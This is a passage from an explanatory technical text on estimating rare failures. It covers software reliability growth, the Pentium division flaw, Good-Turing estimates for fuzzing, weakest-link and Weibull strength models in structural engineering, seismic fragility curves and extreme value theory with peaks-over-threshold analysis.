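The next table shows the expected failures per million hours that these formulas give for 100 defects. In the equal case, every defect causes one failure per 10,000 hours, and in the exponential case that is the average rate. The reciprocal spread covers five tenfold ranges, from one failure per 100 hours to one per 10 million.

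| Spread of rates | After 10,000 hours | After 100,000 hours | After 1 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3,679 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| Exponential | 2,500 | 83 | 1 |
| Reciprocal | 868 | 86 | 8 |
| Limit, N/(et) | 3,679 | 368 | 37 |

The program with the reciprocal spread goes from the most reliable of the three after 10,000 hours to the least reliable after a million. It always has rarer defects left, so each tenfold increase in use cuts its failure rate only to about a tenth. When all the defects have equal rates, the rest appear soon after the first few, and the program quickly becomes almost perfect.

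*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) describes two standard growth models that differ in much the same way. The basic model assumes that all faults are equally likely to cause failures, and its failure rate falls exponentially with time. The logarithmic model assumes that some faults are more likely to cause failures than others and that each fix reduces the failure rate by less than the one before. Its failure rate eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t. Musa and Ackerman recommend the logarithmic model particularly when a program receives some inputs far more often than others. An engineer who used the basic model for such a program would expect it to be free of failures much too soon.

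The evidence favours a wide spread of failure rates. Nagel and Skrivan found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as they corrected errors, so each fix cut the rate by roughly the same factor. Rates that form a geometric sequence, in which each is a fixed fraction of the one before, would produce this pattern. Such a sequence has about the same number of rates in each tenfold range, as in the reciprocal case. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (Wagner and Fischer, 2006) reports the same pattern in several older telecommunications projects at Siemens.

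The model based on a geometric sequence predicted failures consistently well across several projects from Siemens and the US Department of Defense. On each project, however, at least one of the four rival models did better. One of these was very accurate on most projects but had a relative error of about 6 on one from Siemens. A geometric sequence is therefore a reasonable assumption, but these data do not show that it is the correct one.

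A mixture of frequent and rare defects should also produce a survival curve that falls steeply and then flattens. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models*, a post on a software researcher's blog, plots such a curve for 2,860 security vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The share still unfixed drops steeply for the first 1,000 days, then declines slowly for more than 16 years. The comparison is loose because people search for security flaws deliberately rather than waiting for ordinary use to trigger them. The curve also includes only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found.

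### Tests on real programs

Bishop and Bloomfield tried their limit on data from PODS, an experiment in which three programs performed the same task. The experimenters ran all three on the same inputs and corrected the fault whenever the outputs disagreed. Bishop and Bloomfield treated the three as one program with 31 distinct faults. The reciprocal of the limit on the failure rate, et/N, is a minimum for the average time to the next failure. With N = 31 faults and t = 10,000 cycles of use, the minimum is about 880 cycles.

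On randomly chosen inputs, most observed times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum. One was far shorter because a correction had introduced a fault. Inputs from a simulated industrial plant gave a very similar result. The test was easier than a real assessment would be, because Bishop and Bloomfield already knew how many faults the experiment had found.

For three industrial systems, the total number of faults, N, had to be guessed at about one and a half times the number of known faults. The predictions held less well for these systems. In two older data sets from software under test or in use, the average time between failures varied widely and sometimes fell below the predicted minimum. In a telephone switch, it was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, then dropped after long use, apparently when new sites with different configurations came into service. Adding a measurement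 of the switch's initial failure rate tightened the prediction. It then stayed within a factor of three of the observed rate as that rate fell from about one failure a day to about one a year.

According to Shape of Code, nearly all the data behind software reliability models comes from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s, and there is too little of it to show that any model consistently predicts better than the others.

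The derivation of N/(et) assumes that programmers notice and correctly fix a defect the first time it causes a failure, that fixing one defect does not change the rates of the others, and that the input distribution stays the same. Bishop and Bloomfield examined what happens when these assumptions fail.

If it takes d failures on average before programmers find and fix a defect, the limit rises to Nd/(et), so it is ten times as high if users report only one failure in ten. If a fix at time c replaces one defect with another, the new defect can contribute up to 1/(e(t − c)), because it has existed only since c. An occasional bad fix can therefore matter a great deal soon afterwards, as the outlier in the PODS data shows, but it matters little in the long run, when this limit is almost the same as 1/(et).

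A change in how a program is used has a similar effect. If users have only tried one of its several modes, the others have had no time in use, however long the program has run. Failures then come in bursts as users reach each new mode. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the limit to hold again once use has covered all the modes for long enough, but it can't be relied on when users first try a new mode.

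### One flaw, 27,000 years or 24 days

A defect's failure rate depends on the user as well as the defect. Intel and IBM publicly disagreed about this in 1994 over the Pentium, then Intel's newest processor for personal computers. A few entries were missing from a table that the chip used for division, so it returned slightly wrong answers for certain pairs of numbers. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, discovered the flaw while computing reciprocals of prime numbers, which involved far more division than most people's work.

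Intel calculated that the flaw would affect about one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers. It assumed that a typical spreadsheet user performed about 1,000 divisions a day and concluded that such a user would get a wrong answer once every 27,000 years. IBM estimated one wrong answer every 24 days and stopped shipping computers with the chip.

The two estimates of the same flaw differ by a factor of about 400,000. Most of the gap comes from how many divisions a day each company assumed. IBM assumed 4.2 million, 4,200 times Intel's figure, because a spreadsheet recalculates many cells at once. The rest comes from the error rate. IBM estimated one error in 100 million divisions, 90 times Intel's rate, arguing that the values in real spreadsheets hit the faulty cases much more often than random numbers do.

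Both companies had an interest in the answer, since Intel was facing demands to replace the chips and IBM was promoting a rival processor. But both estimates depended on how the chip was used as well as on the chip itself, so no amount of testing on random numbers could have decided between them. That would have required a record of which numbers spreadsheet users actually divide, and how often.

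Even by Intel's figure of one error per user every 27,000 years, a million users would together encounter about 37 errors a year. Intel eventually offered to replace every affected chip and set aside $475 million for the cost.

### Estimating the probability of something new

Bishop and Bloomfield's limit requires an estimate of the number of defects. During the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a method that needs no such estimate, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing method uses only the observations so far to estimate the probability that the next one will be of a kind not seen before.

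Suppose that a tester runs a program on n random inputs and records which path each input takes through the code. Let f₁ be the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. The estimated probability that the next input will take a new path is

f₁/n

To see why, we can set aside one of the n inputs at random and check whether its path appears among the others. Since f₁ of the n inputs took a path that no other input took, the chance that the path would be new is f₁/n.

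The algebra closely resembles the derivation of N/(et). A path with probability p appears exactly once in n inputs with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over all paths and dividing by n, the average value of f₁/n is the sum of

p(1 − p)^(n−1)

This is exactly the average probability that, after n − 1 inputs, the next one follows a new path. Each term is the counterpart of r × e^(−rt) for separate tests. But here the tester can estimate the probability from the number of paths seen exactly once, without knowing how many paths there are or how likely each one is.

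For example, suppose 10,000 inputs take 40 different paths, six of which appear only once. The estimated probability that the next input takes a new path is 6/10,000, or 0.06%, so the tester can expect to wait about 1,700 inputs for one. If only two paths have appeared exactly once after 90,000 more inputs, the estimate falls to 2/100,000, or 0.002%.

Fuzzing tools automatically generate large numbers of inputs and check whether the program fails. Marcel Böhme and colleagues treat the program's behaviours as ecologists treat the species in a forest. If no input has yet caused a failure, the first failure will be a new kind of behaviour. The probability that the next input reveals a new behaviour is therefore at least as large as the residual risk, which is the probability that it reveals a failure.

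In the example, this puts the residual risk at about 0.06% or less. The 3/n rule gives a tighter upper limit on the failure probability from the same 10,000 clean inputs, 0.03% with 95% confidence. Testers can still use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how much unexplored behaviour the fuzzer is reaching, and so whether running it for longer is likely to turn up anything new.

The estimate can also be too low. If every path seen so far has appeared at least twice, f₁ is zero and so is the estimated probability of anything new, even though unseen paths may remain. For example, a program might take one familiar path on nearly every input and fail on 1 in 10,000. A test of 10,000 inputs would have a 37% chance of including no failure, and the tester would then estimate the risk at zero.

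Many modern fuzzers make this problem worse because they do not draw their inputs independently. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations on it. A rare path that has appeared once soon appears many times, so f₁ falls even if the unexplored part of the program has not shrunk. Böhme and colleagues found that the ordinary estimate then understates the residual risk, and they have worked on corrections.

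Good-Turing estimates also apply only to the inputs that the fuzzer generates. A random string of characters and a customer's spreadsheet exercise very different parts of a program, so a residual risk of 0.002% per generated input could correspond to a much higher or lower failure probability in use. The estimate gives the total probability of unseen behaviour, but does not show whether that behaviour is all harmless or includes a catastrophic failure. A fuzzer that detected only crashes could have run the Pentium's faulty divisions repeatedly without reporting a problem, because the chip returned an ordinary-looking number each time.

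## How do the largest flaws and weakest parts set the chance that a structure breaks?

Structures, like programs, contain defects, such as a crack that lowers the load at which a cable breaks. The chance of failure depends on how the heaviest loads combine with the weakest parts, and tests of ordinary specimens reveal little about either.

### Where the two tails overlap

To calculate the failure probability, take each possible load x, multiply its probability by the chance that the strength is below x, and add up the results:

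failure probability = ∫ f(x) F(x) dx

Here f is the probability density of the load, and F(x) is the chance that the strength is below x. Nearly all of the chance of failure comes from loads in the range where the upper tail of the load distribution overlaps the lower tail of the strength distribution. Lighter loads add little because hardly any structure is weak enough to break under them, as do more extreme loads because they hardly ever occur.

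For the steel cables in the first section (average strength 100 kilonewtons, average load 50, both normal with a standard deviation of 10), the integral again gives 2 failures in 10,000. In the average failure, the load is about 77 and the strength is about 73. Neither value is extraordinary on its own, since loads exceed 77 on about one day in 270 and about one cable in 270 is weaker than 73.

If strengths vary little, the failure probability depends almost entirely on the tail of the load distribution. Tong, Cho and colleagues (2008), in *Quantification of Structural Probability of Failure Due to Extreme Events*, simulated structures under heavy-tailed loads and compared the chance that a load exceeds the median strength with the failure probability. In one set of runs, the average strength was 2.5 times the average load, and the loads had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation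 divided by mean) of 20%. The chance of a load above the median strength was 96% of the failure probability when strengths varied by 4%, but 36% when they varied by 20%.

### Three laws that agree in the middle

Suppose a cable carries a constant load of 50. Its failure probability is the chance that its strength is below 50. The table compares three distributions that engineers often use for strength, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

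| Chance that strength is below | Lognormal | Normal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15.7% | 15.9% | 15.3% |
| 80 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 70 | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 130 |
| 60 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 1 in 380 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 7,600 |

The three laws give nearly the same results for the weakest sixth of the cables, but at 50 the lognormal and Weibull results differ by a factor of 50 million. Structural engineers call this tail sensitivity.

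The choice of strength distribution matters much less when the load varies. With the normal loads of the earlier example, the integral gives 1 failure in 10,000 for lognormal strengths, 2 for normal and 10 for Weibull. The typical failure then happens at a strength of around 70, where the distributions do not yet differ greatly. Choosing the wrong distribution therefore matters more as the engineer aims for a smaller failure probability.

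A small batch of tests is not enough to distinguish the laws. Among 20 cables, the expected number weaker than 80 is 0.3 under the lognormal law, 0.5 under the normal and 0.8 under the Weibull. A few hundred tests could rule out at least one law, because Weibull strengths here have a longer tail on the weak side and lognormal strengths have a longer tail on the strong side. But nearly all of those results come from the middle of the distribution, so we can use them to estimate the tail only if the same formula describes the middle and the tail.

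Even an engineer who knows that strength follows a normal distribution still has to estimate its mean and standard deviation. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, show that when the standard deviation is known and the mean is estimated from n tests, the engineer should treat the next strength as normal with a standard deviation larger by a factor of √(1 + 1/n). If ten tests average 100 and the standard deviation is known to be 10, this raises the chance of a strength below 50 from 3 in 10 million to 9 in 10 million. If the standard deviation of 10 is also estimated from those tests, the usual Bayesian calculation replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which has much heavier tails, and the chance becomes about 5 in 10,000, higher than the Weibull figure in the table.

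### A chain and its weakest link

Leonardo da Vinci recorded in his notebooks that short wires were stronger than long ones. According to *Is Wood a Material?*, artisans had known for centuries that the same was true of ropes, although Galileo reasoned that it could not be. Every part of a rope carries the same load, so a longer rope is more likely to break because it has more places where it could be weak.

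Model the rope as a chain of n links with independent strengths. If F(x) is the chance that one link is weaker than x, the chain survives a load of x only if every link does, which has probability

(1 − F(x))^n

This is the same formula as for n uses without a failure, with links in place of uses. *Smaller specimens of the same properties are less vulnerable than larger ones* (Rosenhouse, 2008) gives the example of a wire in which each unit length holds with probability 0.9, so ten lengths in a row hold with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

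When n is large, a load that a chain is likely to survive is one that very few links would fail, so only the lower tail of F matters. Suppose that this tail follows a power law, F(x) ≈ (x/s)^m, where s and m are constants. For large n, (1 − (x/s)^m)^n is close to e^(−n(x/s)^m), so the chance that the chain breaks at or below x is

1 − e^(−n(x/s)^m)

This is Weibull's law, which Waloddi Weibull published in 1939. The exponent m is the Weibull modulus, and a high modulus means little scatter in strength. Multiplying n by some factor has the same effect as dividing s by the m-th root of that factor, so average strength falls in proportion to n^(−1/m). With a modulus of 12, a chain ten times as long is 17% weaker on average, and one a thousand times as long is 44% weaker.

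The risk at a given load rises much faster than the strength falls. A chain of 1,000 links has a 12% chance of breaking at a load of 50 if each link follows the Weibull column of the table, but only about a 0.03% chance if each link follows the normal column.

The weakest of many links follows Weibull's law only if the lower tail of the material's strength distribution falls toward zero like a power of the strength x. Rosenhouse argues that Weibull's law is the only suitable one because the other two that extreme value theory allows (see the next section) permit negative strengths, but ruling out negative strengths isn't enough. Lognormal strengths are never negative, yet the weakest of many lognormal links doesn't follow Weibull's law, because the lognormal's lower tail falls faster than any power of x.

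### From the size of a flaw to strength

Fracture mechanics supplies one possible origin. Griffith's theory gives the stress at which a crack of half-length a spreads through a brittle material:

σ = √(2Eγ/(πa))

E is the stiffness of the material, and γ is the energy needed to create a unit area of new surface. Strength is therefore proportional to 1/√a, so making a crack four times as long halves the strength.

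Suppose flaw sizes have a heavy Pareto tail, so the chance of a flaw longer than a is proportional to a^(−k). A part is weaker than x if its flaw is longer than a constant divided by x², which happens with probability proportional to x^(2k). This is the power law required for the chain argument, with m = 2k. A modulus of 12 corresponds to k = 6, so flaws twice as long are 64 times as rare.

*Statistics and Microphysics of the Fracture of Glass* describes a similar model in which each site in the glass has a "fracture readiness", roughly the reciprocal of its strength. If fracture readiness has a power-law tail, the tail's exponent determines the Weibull modulus, regardless of how many sites the sample contains. If the tail is exponential or normal, the scatter in strength depends on the number of sites, so researchers can estimate that number from the scatter they measure in the laboratory.

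Real materials often violate the assumptions behind weakest-link laws. *Scaling of Fracture Strength in Disordered Quasi-Brittle Materials* lists these assumptions, including that groups of defects do not interact and that the first break causes the whole system to fail. A material whose parts vary widely in strength usually survives the first break. Concrete, for example, can take considerable damage before it fails. *Fracture strength* (2014) cites the audible crackling of such materials as evidence against the weakest-link assumption, and reports that the strength distribution moves away from Weibull's law as the sample grows.

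Treating a structure as a chain that fails when one link breaks can overstate its chance of failure. *Fishnet Statistics for Strength Scaling of Nacreous Imbricated Lamellar Materials* (2017) models materials built like mother-of-pearl, in which the neighbours of a broken link can take over its load. If the structure survives one broken link, a second must break before it fails, which doubles the exponent of the tail at low loads. With a modulus of 12, halving a low load makes failure about 4,000 times less likely in the chain and about 17 million times less likely in the fishnet.

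### Concrete that is normal in the laboratory and Weibull in a dam

Zdeněk Bažant, an engineer at Northwestern University, has argued that the strength of many materials follows one law in the middle of its distribution and another in the tail. His theory covers quasibrittle materials, which are brittle but contain grains or fibres that are not negligibly small compared with the structure. Concrete, rock, sea ice, bone and fibre composites are quasibrittle.

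*Scaling of strength and lifetime probability distributions of quasibrittle structures* (Bažant, Le and Bazant, 2009) models a structure as a chain of elements, each the smallest volume whose failure causes the whole structure to fail. An element is typically two or three grains across. Its strength distribution is close to normal except in the weakest 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 cases, where the tail follows a Weibull power law.

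If the Weibull tail covers the weakest 0.1% of elements, the strength of single-element specimens appears normally distributed in almost any series of tests. In a structure of 100 elements, the weakest element lies in that tail 10% of the time, so the lowest tenth of the structure's strength distribution is Weibull. With 5,000 elements, the probability rises to 99%, and the whole distribution is practically Weibull. The strength of the same concrete can therefore follow a normal distribution in a small laboratory specimen and a Weibull distribution in a large dam.

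This matters for safety factors, the ratio of average strength to permitted load. According to *A probabilistic peridynamic framework* (2022), engineers generally design structures to have a failure probability below 1 in a million per lifetime. If strengths have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, that limit allows a constant load of about 52 under a normal distribution but only 33 under a Weibull distribution, so the safety factor has to rise from 1.9 to 3.0. The paper states that the gap between average strength and permitted load almost doubles, but in this example it grows by 40%. With a standard deviation of 5 it would grow by about 74%, so "almost doubles" is fair only for materials whose strength varies little.

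Several kinds of test support the theory. On a graph scaled so that Weibull's law is a straight line, measured strengths of ceramics, concrete and composites typically follow a straight line at the low end and bend away from it above a kink. Bažant and colleagues used the theory to fit the whole curve closely for four industrial and dental ceramics. Small specimens are also stronger on average than Weibull's law predicts from large ones, which fits the idea that they act like chains with too few links for the law to apply.

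None of this evidence extends to failure probabilities as low as 1 in a million. Earlier investigators had fitted the same ceramic data closely with a Weibull law that has a minimum strength. Bažant and colleagues attribute the close fit to the small number of tests, only a few hundred, and cite Weibull's own 5,000 or so tests on concrete, which that law does not fit well. They derive the power-law tail from cracks that jump from atom to atom, but they describe one step, which relates crack speed at the atomic scale to crack speed at larger scales, as a plausible explanation rather than a proof. The size effect is also ambiguous. *SFEM Analysis of Beams with Scaled Lengths* attributes part of it in concrete to damage concentrating in a zone before a crack opens, which would make larger beams weaker even if the material were perfectly uniform.

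The theory also covers how long a structure lasts under a constant load. The Weibull modulus for lifetime is m/(n + 1), where m is the modulus for strength and n describes how steeply crack speed rises with stress. For composites of Kevlar, a strong synthetic fibre, the modulus is 40 to 50 for strength but only 2.3 to 3 for lifetime. With moduli of 45 and 2.65, making a large structure ten times larger reduces its average strength by about 5% and its average lifetime by about 58%.

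### Looking for flaws and breaking the weak

After inspection and repair, the dangerous flaws left in a structure are the ones the inspectors missed. Suppose the cracks at rivet holes in an aircraft fleet have exponentially distributed lengths that average 1 millimetre, and a crack of 10 millimetres is dangerous. Before inspection, about 45 holes in a million have a crack at least that long.

Inspectors find long cracks more often than short ones, and engineers plot the chance of detection against crack length as a probability-of-detection curve. If the chance of missing a crack of length a is e^(−a/2), inspectors miss 61% of 1-millimetre cracks and 0.7% of 10-millimetre ones. The density of the remaining cracks is proportional to e^(−a) × e^(−a/2) = e^(−1.5a), which falls faster with length than the density before inspection, and the number of dangerous cracks drops to 0.2 per million holes.

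But an inspector may also skip a hole or misread an instrument, regardless of how long the crack is. If that happens at 2% of holes, 1.1 dangerous cracks per million remain, and more than four-fifths of them were missed because of these errors. The tail that remains after inspection then depends mainly on how often inspectors miss large flaws. That rate is hard to measure because large flaws are rare. By the 3/n rule, inspectors would have to find all of about 300 large cracks to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%. A second inspection cuts the share of skipped holes from 2% to 0.04% if inspectors skip holes at random, but it doesn't reduce that share if the same holes are always out of reach.

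Proof loading removes weak parts without finding their flaws. Before a part enters service, engineers apply a load higher than it should ever carry in use, and discard it if it breaks. By Griffith's formula, the longest crack that can survive a load is inversely proportional to the square of that load. If a 10-millimetre crack would break a part in service, a part that survives a proof load 1.5 times the service load has no crack longer than 4.4 millimetres. A crack of that length would have to grow by 5.6 millimetres to break the part in service, and the time this takes limits how long engineers can wait before the next test.

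Proof-loading the cables makes the estimated failure rate depend much less on the unknown tail. With varying loads, the lognormal, normal and Weibull laws gave 1, 2 and 10 failures in 10,000. If engineers first load every cable to 80 and discard those that break, all three laws give about 3.5 failures in 100,000, because the test removes the part of the distribution where the laws differed. The test breaks 1.4% of the cables under the lognormal law and 3.9% under the Weibull. A proof load of 60 would break only 1 cable in 830 even under the Weibull law, but it would prevent less than 40% of the failures, because most failing cables are stronger than 60.

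A proof test guarantees a part's strength only for the kind of stress applied, and only on the day of the test. Cracks can grow afterwards, and the proof load itself can lengthen a crack without breaking the part.

### The chance of failure in an earthquake

Engineers cannot test a finished power station with a real earthquake, so they describe its resistance with a fragility curve, which gives the chance of failure at each level of shaking. Shaking is usually measured by peak ground acceleration in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. To estimate how often the station will fail, engineers multiply the frequency of each level of shaking by the chance of failure at that level, then add the results. This is the load-and-strength integral again, with the earthquake as the load.

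Alderson, in *An examination of the sensitivities resulting from simplified seismic probabilistic risk analysis*, describes the usual form, a lognormal curve with two parameters. The median A is the acceleration at which half of such components fail, and β measures the spread. Part of β comes from real variation between components and earthquakes, and part from the analyst's uncertainty about the median.

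Analysts often fix the curve at its lower end by choosing an acceleration at which they are highly confident that failure is unlikely, then calculating the median for each assumed spread. Alderson's medians correspond to a failure chance of about 1% at 0.2 g. The median is 0.51 g for a spread of 0.4 and 1.02 g for a spread of 0.7.

Suppose that the ground at a site exceeds 0.2 g once in 10,000 years on average, and that earthquakes of twice the acceleration are eight times as rare. Tong and colleagues describe a method that Allin Cornell published in 1996, which multiplies the frequency of earthquakes stronger than the median by a correction for the spread. If the frequency falls as the k-th power of acceleration (here k = 3), the annual risk is

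H(A) × e^(k²β²/2)

where H(A) is the yearly frequency of earthquakes stronger than A. For the component with a median of 0.51 g, the correction is about 2 and the risk is 1.2 in 100,000 a year. For the one with a median of 1.02 g, the correction is about 9 and the risk is 0.7 in 100,000. The median has doubled but the risk has not even halved, because the wider spread puts more probability in the lower tail. Alderson similarly found that the total risk was rather insensitive to the median.

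Alderson objected that this lower tail was unreal. He argued from experience that components do not fail below some minimum acceleration, and he compared the lognormal with curves that fall to zero at that minimum. He set the minimum either at the level the designers had allowed for or 40% above it. In the example, earthquakes weaker than 0.28 g (40% above 0.2 g) cause 19% of the calculated risk with the narrower spread and 43% with the wider one. If Alderson is right and components do not fail below 0.28 g, that share of the risk does not exist.

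However, his minimum also needs evidence. He suggested that engineers could establish it by qualification, for example by testing a component at the required level. If 30 specimens pass such a test, the 3/n rule shows only that fewer than 10% would fail at that level. A qualification test doesn't justify a sharp cut-off the way a proof load does, because it usually covers a few specimens rather than every part.

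### What engineers do about a tail they cannot see

Ditlevsen and Madsen argue that codes of practice should standardise at least the tails of the distributions, because a calculated failure probability depends on the model as well as on the structure. JCSS's *Reliability*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, requires standard types of distribution for this purpose. An engineer who wants to use another type must test it on representative data, but such a test mostly checks the middle of the distribution. A standard tail can also be wrong, and the error would then affect every calculation that uses it. *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* finds that the reliability calculated for buildings under European rules depends strongly on the statistical assumptions.

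In *Sensitivity Weaknesses in Application of Some Statistical Distributions in 1st-Order Reliability Methods*, Sorensen and Enevoldsen (1993) found examples with standard distributions in which increasing a variable's standard deviation, with its mean unchanged, made the structure look more reliable. This can happen with a lognormal load. If its mean stays at 50 while its standard deviation grows, a few enormous loads keep the mean up and most loads become lighter. Once the standard deviation passes about 87, increasing it further lowers the chance of a load above 100.

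*Principle of Normal Tail Approximation* (Ditlevsen, 1981) simplifies the calculation. The method replaces each distribution with a normal one that matches it at the point where failure is most likely, and repeats the match until that point stops moving. For the Weibull cables, the final point is a load and a strength of about 66. Near it, the Weibull strengths behave like normal ones with a mean of 109 and a standard deviation of 16. Subtracting the load from these strengths gives a failure probability of 9.4 in 10,000, close to the 9.6 from the full integral. The method is fast and often accurate, but it reproduces the tail of whatever distribution the user chose, in this case the Weibull.

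Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, thought that the choice of distribution would always be arbitrary when inferred from scarce data. They proposed choosing the distribution that leads to the best design decision, given the costs of being wrong. This tends to produce cautious designs when data are scarce and less cautious ones as data accumulate. The difficulty is then in setting the costs, which include the value of human lives. Ditlevsen and Madsen add that if those costs are set independently of the probability model, the dimensions of a structure will change from one model to the next.

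Ditlevsen and Madsen use calculated failure probabilities to rank designs, because a figure such as 1 in a million has limited power to predict how many structures will fail. A committee can declare a familiar design just safe enough and require other designs to score at least as well. To test the ranking, they suggest gradually relaxing the standard until failures become frequent enough to count, which they think may be the only way.

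The assumed tail can even change which of two designs appears safer. Suppose a second cable is weaker than the usual one but more uniform, with a mean strength of 70 and a standard deviation of 3.8. At a constant load of 50, the usual cable is four times as likely to fail as the uniform one under the normal law (2.9 failures in 10 million against 0.7). Under the Weibull law, the uniform cable is twice as likely to fail (2.6 in 10,000 against 1.3). Comparisons are most reliable between designs whose strengths have a similar spread and shape.

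Two designs with the same failure probability can also differ in how severely they fail. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, give an example in which a heavy-tailed load and a lognormal load each exceed a structure's strength 2.45 times in 10,000. They propose also reporting a buffered failure probability, which is the share of cases in the worst group whose margins, strength minus load, average exactly zero. The group contains all the failures and enough near misses to balance them. For the normal cables, the buffered probability is about 5.4 in 10,000, compared with a failure probability of 2 in 10,000. A heavier tail makes the failures more severe, so more near misses are needed to balance them and the buffered probability rises. But the average includes even the most extreme failures, so the buffered probability depends on even more of the unseen tail than the failure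 probability does.

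## How far can rare failures be extrapolated from observed extremes?

When engineers choose one formula for a whole distribution, as in the previous section, their conclusions about the tail depend on the middle of their data. Extreme value theory extrapolates from only the largest or smallest observations. Its two central theorems show that the tails of very different distributions come to resemble one family of curves, so an analyst needs to estimate only two numbers. One of them, the shape parameter, can change the estimated probability of a rare failure several hundredfold, and estimating it well enough often takes hundreds of extreme observations.

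### The largest of many values

Let M be the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. M usually grows with n, so to see a pattern we subtract a number b and divide by a positive number a, both of which may depend on n. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko proved more fully in 1943, that if the rescaled maximum settles down to any distribution other than a single fixed value, that distribution has the form

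P((M − b)/a ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

Here ξ is the shape parameter, and the formula applies wherever 1 + ξx is positive. The sign of ξ gives three types.

- If ξ = 0, the limit is the Gumbel type, exp(−e^(−x)). Normal, lognormal and exponential distributions all lead to it.
- If ξ is positive, the limit is the Fréchet type, which comes from power-law tails such as the Pareto.
- If ξ is negative, the limit is the reversed Weibull type, which comes only from distributions with an upper bound.

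A simple distribution illustrates each type, with M as the largest of n independent draws. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, M − log n is below x with probability (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. For the Pareto distribution in the first section, whose survival function is 1/x², M/√n is below x with probability (1 − 1/(nx²))^n, which approaches exp(−1/x²), a Fréchet type with shape 0.5. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, n(M − 1) is below a negative number x with probability (1 + x/n)^n, which approaches e^x, a reversed Weibull type with shape −1.

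The theorem also covers minima if we flip the sign of every value. This turns Weibull's law for the weakest of many links into the reversed Weibull type, and a Weibull modulus of m corresponds to a shape of −1/m. For a modulus of 12, the shape is about −0.08.

Extrapolating from observed extremes mainly requires that the distribution of the rescaled maximum converge as the sample grows. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that a large majority of well-known distributions meet this condition. The geometric distribution does not, because the probability at each whole number stays a fixed fraction of the probability remaining in the tail. A distribution whose survival function falls as slowly as 1/log x also fails, because its tail is too heavy.

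### Everything above a threshold

A maximum keeps one value from each batch and throws away the rest, including values that may be nearly as extreme. In the 1970s, statisticians began to use every value above a high threshold u. James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved that under the same condition, the excesses over u approach a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

P(X − u > x, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

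The shape ξ is the same as for the maxima, and σ is a scale in the units of X. When ξ = 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−x/σ).

If the shape ξ is negative, the tail ends σ/|ξ| above the threshold. If ξ is 0, the tail falls exponentially, and each tenfold increase in n adds 2.3σ to the 1-in-n level. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and each tenfold increase in n eventually multiplies the level by 10^ξ, which is about 2 when ξ is 0.3.

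If the formula holds exactly above one threshold, it also holds above every higher one. The shape stays the same, and the scale changes by ξ for each unit the threshold rises.

### One threshold, four answers

The estimated probability of failure is the share of cases that pass the threshold multiplied by the chance that such a case reaches the failure point. Suppose 1% of cases pass the threshold, the scale is 1, and failure happens 5 units beyond the threshold.

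| Shape | Calculation | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | the tail stops at exactly 5 units | 0 |
| −0.15 | 0.01 × 0.25^6.67 | 1 in a million |
| 0 | 0.01 × e^(−5) | 7 in 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 × 2.5^(−3.33) | 5 in 10,000 |

Analysts usually estimate the shape by maximum likelihood, which picks the shape and scale that make the observed excesses most probable. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the shape's large-sample standard error as (1 + ξ)/√k, where ξ is the true shape and k is the number of exceedances (values above the threshold). With 100 exceedances and a true shape of 0, the standard error is 0.1, so an analyst could not rule out shapes from about −0.2 to 0.2. If the scale is held at 1, the failure probability across that range goes from practically zero to 3 in 10,000.

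The same formula gives the number of exceedances needed for an 80% chance of rejecting a wrong shape at the usual 5% significance level.

| Wrong shape | True shape | Exceedances | Total cases, if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | about 100 | 10,000 |
| 0 | −0.15 | about 320 | 32,000 |
| −0.15 | −0.2 | about 2,200 | 220,000 |

When the failure point is this close to the threshold, naive sampling works almost as well as estimating the tail's shape. Among 32,000 cases, about two would fail if the shape were 0, and almost certainly none would if it were −0.15. Estimating the shape reduces the number of cases needed by more when the failure point is farther away. If failure happened 10 units beyond the threshold, a tail with shape 0 would produce one failure in 2.2 million cases on average, but 32,000 cases would still be enough to tell the two shapes apart.

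### Summer rain in Padova

The second theorem leads to a method called peaks over threshold. Belzile and Davison illustrate it with daily rainfall in Padova, Italy. They used the 3,311 days with more than 2 millimetres of rain in July, August and September from 1878 to 2016.

The analyst starts by choosing a threshold. If it is too low, the values above it include ordinary ones that don't follow the limiting formula, which biases the estimate. If it is too high, few values remain above it and the estimate becomes noisy. Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least about 20.

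To help choose a threshold, analysts plot the mean excess, which is the average amount by which the values above a threshold exceed it. Under a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ below 1, the mean excess plotted against the threshold is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so analysts look for the point where the graph straightens. They also refit the model at many thresholds and look for the point above which the estimated shape stops changing. But neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so their estimates tend to agree even when they are wrong.

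Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. In most data the tail begins gradually, so there is no correct threshold. In their simulations, many automatic procedures returned the lowest candidate threshold.

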